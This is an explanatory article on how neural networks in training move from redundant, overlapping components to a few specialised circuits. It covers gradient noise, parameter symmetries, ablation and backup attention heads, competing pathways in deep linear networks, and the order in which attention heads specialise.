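# How neural networks in training go from many overlapping solutions to a few specialised circuits

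## Circuits, redundancy and gradient noise: what the question is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the error, or loss. Nobody specifies how the network should do its task, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out how it works.

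When researchers examine a network at several points in training, and not only at the end, they often see that many parts do overlapping versions of one job early on, and that a few parts do most of it later. We call this shift consolidation. Researchers disagree about what causes it and how general it is.

### Neurons, heads and circuits

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same input, and its outputs feed the next layer. With a single hidden layer between input and output, the whole network fits on one line:

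$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_i$ and $a_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $i$, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $m$ is the number of neurons (the layer's width).

Modern language models are transformers, which have attention heads as well as neurons. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Attention heads move information between positions, and blocks of neurons, called MLP blocks, then process it at each position. Every head and block reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. A circuit is a set of these parts, with the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

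Subject-verb agreement is a good example. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model has to carry the plural from "keys" past the singular "cabinet" to the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced much of this work in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, to one attention head in layer 13. The head writes the subject's number into the residual stream along a single direction, one way for plural and the opposite way for singular. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block then reads that direction. Positive activation makes "are" and "were" more likely, while negative activation favours "is" and "has". When the researchers added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the predicted verb became plural, which shows that the signal affects the choice of verb, at least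 in this model.

### Gradient noise

The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss rises. A step the other way lowers it. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of $B$ examples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

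Here $\theta_t$ is the vector of all the weights at step $t$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each update.

Gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the gradient on the whole training set. Suppose four training examples give some weight the gradients 3, 1, 1 and −1. The full gradient is their average, 1. A batch of one example gives noise of 2, 0, 0 or −2. The noise averages to zero, but a step on the fourth example alone would move the weight in the opposite direction from a step on the full gradient.

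Its strength depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\sigma^2$ now be the variance of the noise from one example. Averaging $B$ independent examples cuts it to $\sigma^2/B$. The update multiplies the noise by $\eta$, so one step shifts the weight by a random amount with variance $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. A smaller learning rate needs more steps to cover the same ground: for a total travel $T$ (steps times learning rate) it needs $T/\eta$ of them. Variances of independent shocks add up:

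$$\frac{T}{\eta}\times\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}=T\sigma^2\,\frac{\eta}{B}$$

Halving the learning rate cuts the variance of each shock to a quarter but doubles the number of shocks, so the total variance halves. Doubling the batch size also halves it. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gave an early version of this ratio, $\eta(N/B-1)$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. In this version, the noise vanishes when the batch is the whole training set, as it should.

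Theorists often treat training as a continuous path with random jitter and write

$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{\eta/B}\;\Sigma(\theta)\,dW$$

where $L$ is the average loss over the training set, $dW$ is pure random motion and $\Sigma(\theta)$ gives the size and shape of the noise at the current weights. Because $\Sigma$ depends on $\theta$, noise can be strong in one region of weight space and absent in another. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, use that unevenness to argue that noise draws SGD towards simpler subnetworks.

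The ratio rule has limits. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that with large batches the noise is so low that the curvature of the loss governs training instead. The choice of algorithm matters more for language models, because most of them train with Adam or a relative of it. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed that when noise dominates the gradient, this estimate is roughly the size of the noise itself. The random part of a step is then about $\eta$ whatever the batch size, and only the useful part changes. To keep both accumulated progress and accumulated noise the same, the learning rate has to grow with $\sqrt{B}$, whereas plain SGD needs it to grow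 in proportion to $B$. Even the square-root rule may not generalise to newer methods. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tried more than 200 candidate rules for Muon, a recent optimiser, and found that the best rule for language modelling was not the best for image classification. An experiment that varies $\eta/B$ under SGD is therefore weak evidence about noise in a large language model.

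### Where redundancy comes from

An over-parameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) uses the term in a related, narrower sense, for a network that is wider than a given function requires. Two symmetries of the one-line formula above explain how redundancy is possible in such a network. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) state both exactly in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*.

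Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the sum of their weighted outputs. A layer of $r$ different neurons has $r!$ such arrangements, which is 24 for four neurons. Attention heads within a layer can also be swapped, because their outputs are added together. A neuron's position therefore has no meaning of its own, and two training runs can form the same circuit in different positions.

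A network can also contain redundant neurons. A neuron whose outgoing weights are zero contributes nothing and can be removed. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, one neuron with the sum of their outgoing weights can replace them. Conversely, a neuron with outgoing weight 1 can be split into two copies with outgoing weights 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1, or 3 and −2. The split doesn't change the network's output on any input, so the loss stays the same.

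When two neurons are exact copies, the loss is the same whether one does all the work or both share it. The outcome then depends on other factors, such as the starting weights, the noise, or weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights during training). Real networks mostly contain near-copies, and for these the loss can still affect which arrangement training produces.

This freedom grows fast as neurons are added. Şimşek and colleagues count 6 separate best solutions for a network that needs exactly three hidden neurons and has three. With a fourth neuron, the best solutions form 60 flat regions, all connected: 24 in which one neuron has no output and 36 in which two neurons are copies. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) reduce a broad class of such changes to three operations on what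 the hidden neurons compute: adding, duplicating and rescaling. They also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, which is one reason to consider weight decay a possible cause of consolidation.

Spare neurons also make training easier. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks from 50 random starting points to imitate a target network with four hidden neurons. Networks with five hidden neurons reached a perfect solution from only a fraction of those starting points, while networks with 45 reached one consistently.

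### Ablation and its blind spot

Researchers study what a component does by switching it off and observing how the network's behaviour changes, a method called ablation. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe its common forms, which replace the component's output with zero, its average over a dataset, or its output on a different prompt. They consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

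The obvious way of using this tool fails when a model has redundant parts. For example, a hypothetical model that has to choose between "is" and "are" might have two heads, A and B, that can each carry the subject's number (singular or plural).

| Heads removed | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | – |
| A | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.59 |

A loss of 0.69 is what the model would get by guessing between the two verbs at random. Testing the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both leaves the model unable to do the task. The rise in loss from removing both heads, minus the rises from removing each alone, measures their redundancy: 0.59 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.56. This difference would be near zero if the heads did unrelated jobs, and negative if they formed a chain in which losing either one broke the behaviour. Heimersheim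 and Nanda compare the redundant arrangement to an OR gate and the chain to an AND gate.

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, provides a well-known real example of redundancy. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it correctly prefers "Mary" as the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified a group of "name mover" heads that increase this preference for the right name, then removed them all at once. The preference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, eight of which the paper labelled as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a larger but still small drop of about 11% (0.28 from a margin of 2.57). When they removed the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

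The number of groups to test grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million triples. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by removing a known circuit and measuring how much more each remaining head matters afterwards. The method recovers the backups well, but it requires a known circuit. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component as long as the rest of the network is intact.

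*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages robustness. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports compensation in the later layers of several models, with the amount varying between attention heads.

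Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair generally comes from counterweights, components that always cancel part of what another component adds. Suppose head A raises the margin for the right answer by 3, and component B always lowers it by a third of whatever A adds. The intact margin is 2. Without A it is 0, without B it is 3, and without both it is 0. Removing A lowers the margin by only 2, although A contributed 3, so B seems to have compensated. The joint test even gives a positive score, 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, although B never did A's job. To tell the two cases apart, they turned a signal down in steps instead of deleting it. A true backup should stay flat and then switch on, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. Of 81 downstream directions in four language models, 68 responded, almost linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights.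 In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded almost linearly, all as counterweights.

That probably does not rule out redundancy. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that four of its eight backup heads closely resembled name mover heads before anyone removed anything. But a high joint score needs a second check before it counts as evidence that two components do the same job, and if removing one of them *improves* performance, that is a reason to doubt it.

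Finding different components in a circuit at two points in training does not by itself show that the mechanism has changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated circuit search 75 times on a simple copying task in five models. The circuits it found differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable.

### Four questions and a hypothesis

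"How does a network consolidate?" runs together several things that can come apart:

1. Which solution wins, when several would fit the training data?
2. How many components survive? One may take over the job, or several may keep sharing it.
3. When does training settle the outcome? It may already be latent in the starting weights, a possibility that research on "winning tickets" (sparse subnetworks that train well alone) has made concrete.
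4. Does the winner stay? A behaviour can persist while the components behind it change, as Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, observed for subject-verb agreement.

A common account answers all four at once. Surplus width produces many partial solutions early in training, gradient noise and competition between them eliminate most, and those that remain become stable circuits. Parts of this account have good support in small networks, but for language models it is still a hypothesis. Yao and colleagues propose, as a conjecture, a version in which a diffuse early circuit is the scaffold for a sparser one.

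Individual steps of the account can also be wrong. If networks consolidate just as much when every batch is the whole training set, gradient noise is not needed. If backup heads in finished models duplicate the main heads, the elimination is incomplete. If the leading head changes long after the behaviour has become reliable, the circuit left by training is not stable.

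## How parallel pathways race to explain the same data

Researchers can exactly solve the training equations of deep linear networks, a simple kind of neural network. In these networks, two pathways that start almost equal can end very unequal, even when every training step uses the whole training set and so has no gradient noise. Competition can therefore consolidate a network without this noise, at least in this setting.

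### Deep linear networks learn one mode at a time

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear function $\sigma$. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so a network with one hidden layer computes $y=W_2W_1x$. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. But they change how it learns, because the gradient for each weight depends on the weights in the other layers.

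Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the course of training for a squared-error loss and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Under those conditions the only thing about the task that affects training is the input-output correlation matrix $C=\sum_i y_ix_i^{T}$, summed over the training examples. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts:

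$$C=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^{T}$$

Each part, called a mode, links a pattern across the inputs, $v_\alpha$, to a pattern across the outputs, $u_\alpha$. Its singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how strong the link is.

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) uses a small dataset of eight objects and 15 properties, arranged like a family tree. All eight objects share one property, and each half of the set, each pair and each single object has one of its own. The strongest mode ($s\approx3.9$) represents what all the objects have in common. The next (2.6) separates the two halves, two modes of strength 1.7 separate the pairs within each half, and four modes of strength 1 separate the two objects in each pair.

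With suitable starting weights, every mode evolves as if it had a tiny network to itself. Let $a$ be the strength with which the first layer carries the mode's input pattern into the hidden layer, and $b$ the strength with which the second layer carries it out again. Then

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The network has learned the mode once $ab=s$. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, their product $u=ab$ follows $\tau\,du/dt=2u(s-u)$, which gives an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while $u$ is small, speeds up as $u$ increases and stops when no error remains.

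The network learns half of a mode of strength $s$ in time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/u_0-1)$, where $u_0$ is the starting value. With $u_0=0.001$, a mode of strength 1 takes about $3.5\tau$ and a mode of strength 4 takes about $1.0\tau$. The network learns strong modes first, so it picks up the broad divisions in the tree before the fine ones.

The modes are fully independent only if they start in separate directions within the hidden layer. When training starts from random weights, they interfere at first, but gradient descent pushes them apart. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula still approximated simulations that started from small random weights. It also approximated a nonlinear (tanh) network on the same task, but they warned that this result was probably specific to the problem.

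### Two pathways, one error signal

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice studied networks that contain several separate stacks of layers. Each stack, or pathway, receives the same input, and the network adds up their outputs. Suppose two pathways contribute $K_1$ and $K_2$ to a mode of strength $s$. As with duplicate neurons, every split with $K_1+K_2=s$ gives the same loss, so the training dynamics determine which split the network learns.

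Both pathways learn from the same remaining error, $s-K_1-K_2$, so whatever one contributes leaves less for the other to learn. The gradient for any weight is this error multiplied by the strengths of all the other layers in its pathway, so a pathway that is slightly ahead gets larger updates. This advantage is greater in deeper pathways because the product includes more layers.

Shi and colleagues drew this as phase portraits, which plot $K_1$ against $K_2$ during training. They took a single mode of strength 10, gave each pathway 2, 3, 8 or 13 layers of weights, and followed training from 100 random starting points. Every trajectory ended on the line $K_1+K_2=10$. As the number of layers grew, the trajectories bent more sharply towards the ends of that line, where a single pathway supplies nearly all of the mode's strength. Larger random differences at the start had the same effect.

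In infinitely wide layers, however, random differences between the starting weights average out, so the pathways begin identical, receive identical updates and share every mode equally. At any finite width a small difference remains, and training can amplify it. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the two pathways end up different even though the same equations govern both.

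In simulations on the eight-object dataset, with layers 1,000 neurons wide, two pathways, each with one hidden layer (two layers of weights), split the modes roughly evenly. With three or four layers of weights the split was uneven, and with seven the strongest modes were each almost entirely in one pathway. Which pathway held a given mode depended on the random start. The pathways compete for each mode separately, so one pathway may take several. Nonlinear networks using tanh or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, showed the same trend after longer training.

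Shi and colleagues connect this to AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Its designers split it into two streams to fit it on two graphics processors. One stream came to respond largely to colour and the other largely to texture. The resemblance is suggestive but doesn't test the theory, because AlexNet differs from a linear network in many ways.

### The race with numbers

The effect of depth is easiest to see in a simplified case with no matrices at all. Let each of two pathways be a product of $D$ equal weights, so that they contribute $w_1^D$ and $w_2^D$, and let the target for their sum be 1. The weights start at 0.11 and 0.10. In continuous-time training, or gradient flow, each weight follows

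$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=w_i^{D-1}\left(1-w_1^D-w_2^D\right)$$

The bracket is the shared error. Dividing by $w_i$ gives the percentage growth rate, which is $w_i^{D-2}$ times the error. For $D=2$ both weights grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio never changes. For $D=3$ the larger weight's percentage growth rate is initially 10% higher than the smaller one's, and for $D=4$ it is 21% higher. This advantage increases as the gap between the weights widens.

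Dividing the equation for $w_1$ by the equation for $w_2$ cancels the error and leaves a quantity that stays constant throughout training. This quantity and the condition $w_1^D+w_2^D=1$ together determine the final shares.

| Weights per pathway | What stays constant | First pathway's share at the start | Its final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $w_1/w_2$ | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | $1/w_2-1/w_1$ | 57% | 87% |
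| 4 | $1/w_2^2-1/w_1^2$ | 59% | 99.7% |

With four weights per pathway, the smaller weight has only grown from 0.10 to about 0.23 by the time the error is gone. Its pathway contributes the fourth power of that weight, which is 0.003. Gradient flow then stops, so the losing pathway stays weak but doesn't disappear. Removing it would take some other process, such as weight decay.

Two pathways that start exactly equal stay equal at any depth, which matches the infinite-width limit. When they start unequal, the winner's share also depends on the overall size of the starting weights. With three weights per pathway, making the starting values ten times smaller (0.011 and 0.010) raises the winner's share from 87% to 99.9%, because the weights in both pathways have further to grow before the error is eliminated.

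Real pathways have matrices in place of single weights, and in very wide networks their inner layers start from large random matrices. These exact percentages therefore don't apply to them, but the dependence on depth still holds. For strong modes, Shi and colleagues derive the same relation between the growth rates of two pathways as in the scalar case.

### Why shared weights learn faster

In these examples the pathways have the same structure, and only chance puts one ahead. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied networks whose wiring gives some pathways a lead. They took a deep linear network and added gates, which turn neurons or connections on or off depending on the input. The network is linear when the gates are fixed, but it can compute nonlinear functions because different inputs open different pathways.

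A simple example is exclusive-or (XOR), where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. No linear network can solve XOR, but a gated network can solve it with four pathways, each open for one of the four input combinations. The gated network's calculated loss curve closely matched that of an ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons and small initial weights.

The gates leave the mathematics largely intact. If the correlations along all the routes split into the same modes, then the strength $B_e$ of one mode in a weight matrix $e$ follows

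$$\tau\frac{dB_e}{dt}=\sum_{p\ni e}B_{p\setminus e}\,\big[\text{remaining error on route }p\big]$$

The sum runs over every route $p$ from input to output that passes through $e$, and $B_{p\setminus e}$ is the product of the other strengths along that route. A matrix that lies on many routes gets a contribution from each, so it learns faster, other things being equal. The paper's term for this is pathway counting.

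The routing task in the same paper shows how large the effect is. The network has $M$ groups of inputs and $M$ groups of outputs, and on each trial it has to send a signal from one input group to one output group, which makes $M^2$ possible routes. Every input group and every output group has its own weights, but all the routes pass through one matrix in the middle. Let $B_1$ be the strength of a mode in the input and output weights, and $B_2$ its strength in the middle. Writing $E$ for the remaining error,

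$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{1}{M}B_1B_2E,\qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=B_1^2E$$

The factor $1/M$ appears because each input or output matrix takes part in only one $M$th of the training. Under these equations, $MB_1^2-B_2^2$ stays constant. If all the weights start near zero, this constant is also near zero, so $B_2\approx\sqrt{M}\,B_1$. The shared matrix therefore changes about $\sqrt{M}$ times as much as the others, or three times as much with nine groups. Results from simulations with seven groups were consistent with this, especially for the stronger modes.

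The same network could also solve the task with a separate hidden pathway for each route. With ten groups, a dedicated middle matrix learns from only one of the hundred routes, while a fully shared one learns from all of them. If a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one reduces the error first and leaves the dedicated ones little to learn. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen conclude that gradient descent in these networks is biased towards shared representations.

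The researchers tested this by leaving some routes out of training. A network with shared middle weights should handle an untrained route, because other routes have already trained its weights for that input group and that output group. Error on the untrained routes became low once each input group had been paired with about 40% of the output groups. With fewer pairings, the shared solution didn't learn enough faster than the alternatives to win reliably. The threshold was also about 40% on tasks made from two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 routes. However, these were still gated linear networks, and for CIFAR-10 an existing image network first converted the pictures into features.

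This kind of consolidation leaves fewer components performing each task, but the remaining components each perform more tasks. A network can therefore become less redundant while its components become less task-specific.

### When the gates are not given

The main weakness of the neural race reduction is that researchers choose the gates in advance. In a ReLU network, the weights determine which neurons are active for each input, so the pathways can change as the weights change.

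Jarvis, Klein and colleagues narrowed this gap in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025). They point out that a gated linear network can always imitate a ReLU network by copying its gates at every step. That explains nothing, so they looked for cases where a few fixed gating patterns are enough.

In one experiment, researchers added a third input to the XOR problem that separates the two classes by a margin of $2\Delta$. For any $\Delta$ above zero, a network can classify the examples using the third input alone. The researchers calculated how fast two gated networks would learn, one with two pathways that exploited the margin and one with four pathways that treated each example separately. The two are equally fast at $\Delta=\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. An ordinary ReLU network closely followed whichever was faster. Below that value, where the four-pathway network was faster, the ReLU network drew a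 nonlinear boundary even though a simpler, straight one would have worked.

They then trained ReLU networks to report the properties of objects in three different contexts. The network behaved like four overlapping modules rather than one module for each context. The context-specific modules were each active in two of the three contexts and corrected one another's errors. Adding contexts or hidden layers strengthened this reuse of neurons. The result supports the bias towards sharing in a more realistic type of network, but the calculations still hold the gates constant from the start of training. Someone has to find the right gating pattern, from the trained network if necessary, before the theory can describe the race.

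### The plateau before neurons specialise

Nonlinear networks can also spend a long time with all their neurons doing the same thing. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed this with a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher". Both networks had one hidden layer of neurons with S-shaped activation functions and added up those neurons' outputs. The student trained on a new random example at every step.

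When the student and teacher networks each had three hidden neurons, the student's error fell quickly and then stayed on a plateau near 0.02. Each student neuron had become an equal blend of all three teacher neurons, with an overlap of about 0.26 with each (a perfect match would be 1). The student was fully redundant on this plateau because its neurons all did the same thing.

The plateau is unstable. If one student neuron moves slightly towards one teacher neuron and away from the others, training amplifies the move exponentially. At first this barely changes the error, so the neurons begin to separate while performance still looks flat. Eventually every student neuron specialises in a different teacher neuron, all at about the same time, and the error falls towards zero.

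Saad and Solla found that the length of the plateau depends on the learning rate and on how asymmetric the starting weights are. They started the overlaps at no more than $10^{-12}$. A difference of that size, growing exponentially, takes about 28 time constants to reach order 1, compared with 14 from $10^{-6}$, so making the starting difference a million times larger only halves the wait. In their explanation, the random starting weights supply the asymmetry needed to escape the plateau. Gradient noise isn't required, and the calculation drops the term in which fluctuations between single examples accumulate.

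This outcome differs from that of linear pathways, where one pathway learns most of a mode and leaves little for the other to learn. Here the teacher has three different neurons, so each student neuron can match a different one.

Later work traced the plateau to a symmetry: hidden neurons can be swapped without changing the network's output. Inoue, Park and Okada (2002), in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break this symmetry when the teacher's neurons resemble one another. Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the network's output, had no plateau in the limit of a low learning rate. A long redundant phase therefore comes partly from the training algorithm.

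Specialisation also depends on the amount of data. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) used statistical physics to find which solutions are typical for a given number of examples. With too few examples, only the unspecialised solution exists. For two hidden neurons, specialisation begins at a critical number of examples, where the learning curve has a kink. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) extended this kind of calculation to very wide networks. Beyond the critical point, networks with 10 and with a million hidden neurons had the same error curves, so in this model extra width neither prevents specialisation nor improves its result.

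### Unequal starting weights

The race between pathways only describes networks whose weights start small. Large random weights already provide enough features to solve the task, so the hidden layers hardly need to change, and the network may not specialise even with enough data and a long training run. In the routing task, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen found that networks with large starting weights fitted the training routes perfectly but formed no shared representation and failed on the untrained routes.

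The balance between layers also matters. Take two linear neurons whose incoming weights start at zero and whose outgoing weights start at 1 and 0.1. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, so the first neuron begins learning ten times as fast. Under gradient flow, the first neuron's weights remain ten times as large as the second's in both layers, so their contributions end up in the ratio $1^2:0.1^2$, or 100 to 1. One neuron can therefore dominate without extra depth, and the even split that Shi and colleagues saw with a single hidden layer depends on how the weights start.

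*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron's imbalance as $\lambda=h^2-\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $h$ is its outgoing weight and $w$ its incoming weights. For a linear neuron, $\lambda$ stays constant throughout training, and the speed of learning depends on $\sqrt{4s^2+\lambda^2}$ when the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. In their analysis, the network specialises if the faster of two neurons finishes learning before the slower one has properly begun. The slower neuron's start is then delayed further and further, because the error that drives its learning is shrinking. Specialisation became more likely as the faster neuron's imbalance grew, and less likely as the slower neuron's did.

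Jarvis, Lee and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, with two student neurons and a teacher that had only one. Whether one student neuron took over depended most on how unequal the two outgoing weights were at the start, for both ReLU and S-shaped neurons. By choosing the starting weights, they produced ReLU networks that specialised and S-shaped ones that didn't, the opposite of what earlier research had suggested.

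The evidence from larger networks is thinner. The same researchers trained a variational autoencoder on pictures of simple 3D shapes. This type of network compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. When they made the early layers' starting weights smaller and the final layer's larger by the same factor, those numbers corresponded more cleanly to separate properties of the picture, while reconstruction quality barely changed.

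## How attention heads stop learning the same pattern

Attention heads in the same layer of a transformer are interchangeable, like the hidden neurons in Saad and Solla's student network, and they too can be near-copies of one another for part of training. In small transformers, researchers have seen heads separate from the rest one at a time, in an order that depends on the data. Heads separate when some error remains that more copies of the first pattern can't remove, and otherwise they can stay near-copies.

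### What an attention head computes

At each position in the text, a head takes a weighted average of what the residual stream holds at that position and the earlier ones, then multiplies the result by a matrix. To get the weights, it turns the current position's numbers into a query $q$ and every available position's numbers into a key $k_s$. With $x_s$ for the contents of position $s$,

$$a_s=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_s}}{\sum_r e^{q\cdot k_r}},\qquad \text{output}=V\sum_s a_s x_s$$

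The weights $a_s$ are the head's attention pattern, and $V$ is its value matrix. A head therefore has to learn both where to attend and how to transform what it attends to.

The formula for the weights, called softmax, makes them all positive and makes them add up to 1. If one of five positions has a score ($q\cdot k_s$) of 6 and the others have 0, that position gets 99% of the weight. If all five have the same score, each gets 20%. Because the weights always add up to 1, a head attends to something even when no position is relevant.

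### The strongest pattern attracts every head

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, designed a task that needs several attention patterns. Each new token in a sequence depends on the previous 12, which form three groups of four:

$$x_t\sim\text{softmax}\left(A_1\bar x_1+A_2\bar x_2+A_3\bar x_3\right)$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the average of the tokens in group $k$, and the fixed random matrix $A_k$ turns that average into scores for the 50 possible next tokens. $A_1$ is 1.7 times as strong as $A_2$, which is 1.7 times as strong as $A_3$, so the four most recent tokens matter most. One head per group is enough to solve the task.

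The paper's experiment used a transformer with one block and three heads. At the start of training, every head spread its attention evenly. After 60 steps, all three attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had a group of its own. The paper calls the first part of this process competitive and the second part cooperative. "Competitive" is slightly misleading, since no head wins in the first phase and all three learn and share the same pattern.

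The network's predictions went through the same stages. Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers that could use only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full network's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. So at each stage the network learned an attention pattern together with the matrix that goes with it.

To explain why the heads start with the same pattern, the researchers analysed a simpler regression task in which each group is a single position. Training follows gradient flow on the average loss over all possible data, so there is no gradient noise. The equations for head $k$ are

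$$\frac{dV_k}{dt}=(G-P)\,a_k,\qquad \frac{da_k}{dt}=\Pi(a_k)^2\,V_k^{T}(G-P)$$

where $G$ is the target, $P$ is the combined prediction of all the heads, and $\Pi(a)=\text{diag}(a)-aa^{T}$. As in the race between linear pathways, every head learns from the same remaining error, $G-P$.

Suppose the value matrices start at zero and attention starts out even. The attention weights can't change until the value matrices do, because their equation contains $V_k$. The value matrices first grow as a mixture of all the patterns, then push attention towards each pattern's position with a force that increases with the square of the pattern's strength. The strongest pattern has the same advantage in every head, so all the heads start to attend to it.

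If the heads start exactly equal, they converge to a state in which each attends only to the strongest pattern's position and supplies an equal share of that pattern's matrix. Heads that initially differ by a small amount $\epsilon$ stay close to the path that equal heads follow for a time at least proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$.

### How one head leaves the group

Once the heads have learned the first pattern, only the weaker patterns contribute to the error. In the paper's simulation, the pattern strengths were 2.89, 1.7 and 1. Because the patterns are orthogonal, the total squared error is the sum of the squared strengths.

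| Stage | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | none | 12.24 |
| All heads share pattern 1 | pattern 1 (0.96) | pattern 1 (0.96) | pattern 1 (0.96) | 3.89 |
| One head has left | pattern 1 (1.45) | pattern 2 (1.70) | pattern 1 (1.45) | 1.00 |
| All heads specialised | pattern 1 (2.89) | pattern 2 (1.70) | pattern 3 (1.00) | 0 |

The numbers in brackets show how much of a pattern's strength each head supplies. When a head stops supplying pattern 1, the heads that still supply it make up the lost share.

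A head with all its attention on one position would be stuck, because $\Pi(a)$ would be zero, but softmax always leaves a little attention elsewhere. The value matrix of the head that switches patterns starts to approach the second pattern's matrix while the head still attends mostly to the first position. For a while, the head applies the right matrix to the wrong token. The other heads cancel this mistake by learning the negative of the same matrix, and their correction fades as the switching head's attention moves to the second position. Yüksel and colleagues found these temporary negative values in both the simulated equations and a simplified transformer trained on the original task. This supports the mechanism better than the matching order of stages alone.

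The proofs need fairly special conditions. The inputs must be uncorrelated, and the patterns must be orthogonal and differ in strength. The heads must start nearly equal. For the second phase, the leaving head must already lean towards the second pattern, never return to the first, and keep some attention outside the first two positions. The proof also assumes that the other heads adjust quickly. The theory therefore describes how a head can leave the first pattern, but doesn't cover every case in which this happens.

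Experiments tested several of these conditions. When the heads started exactly equal, the network learned the first pattern and never progressed beyond it. Training on batches of 3,000 from 9,000 sequences added some gradient noise, but this couldn't separate the heads because identical heads receive identical gradients from every batch. When the researchers made the three patterns equally strong, the network learned one of them first by chance and then the other two at the same time.

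The two phases also appeared with fresh data at every step and with SGD in place of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Removing weight decay made almost no difference, but smaller training sets led to fewer stages. With 600 sequences, the network gave little attention to the third group even after it had begun to overfit.

### When a surplus head adds noise

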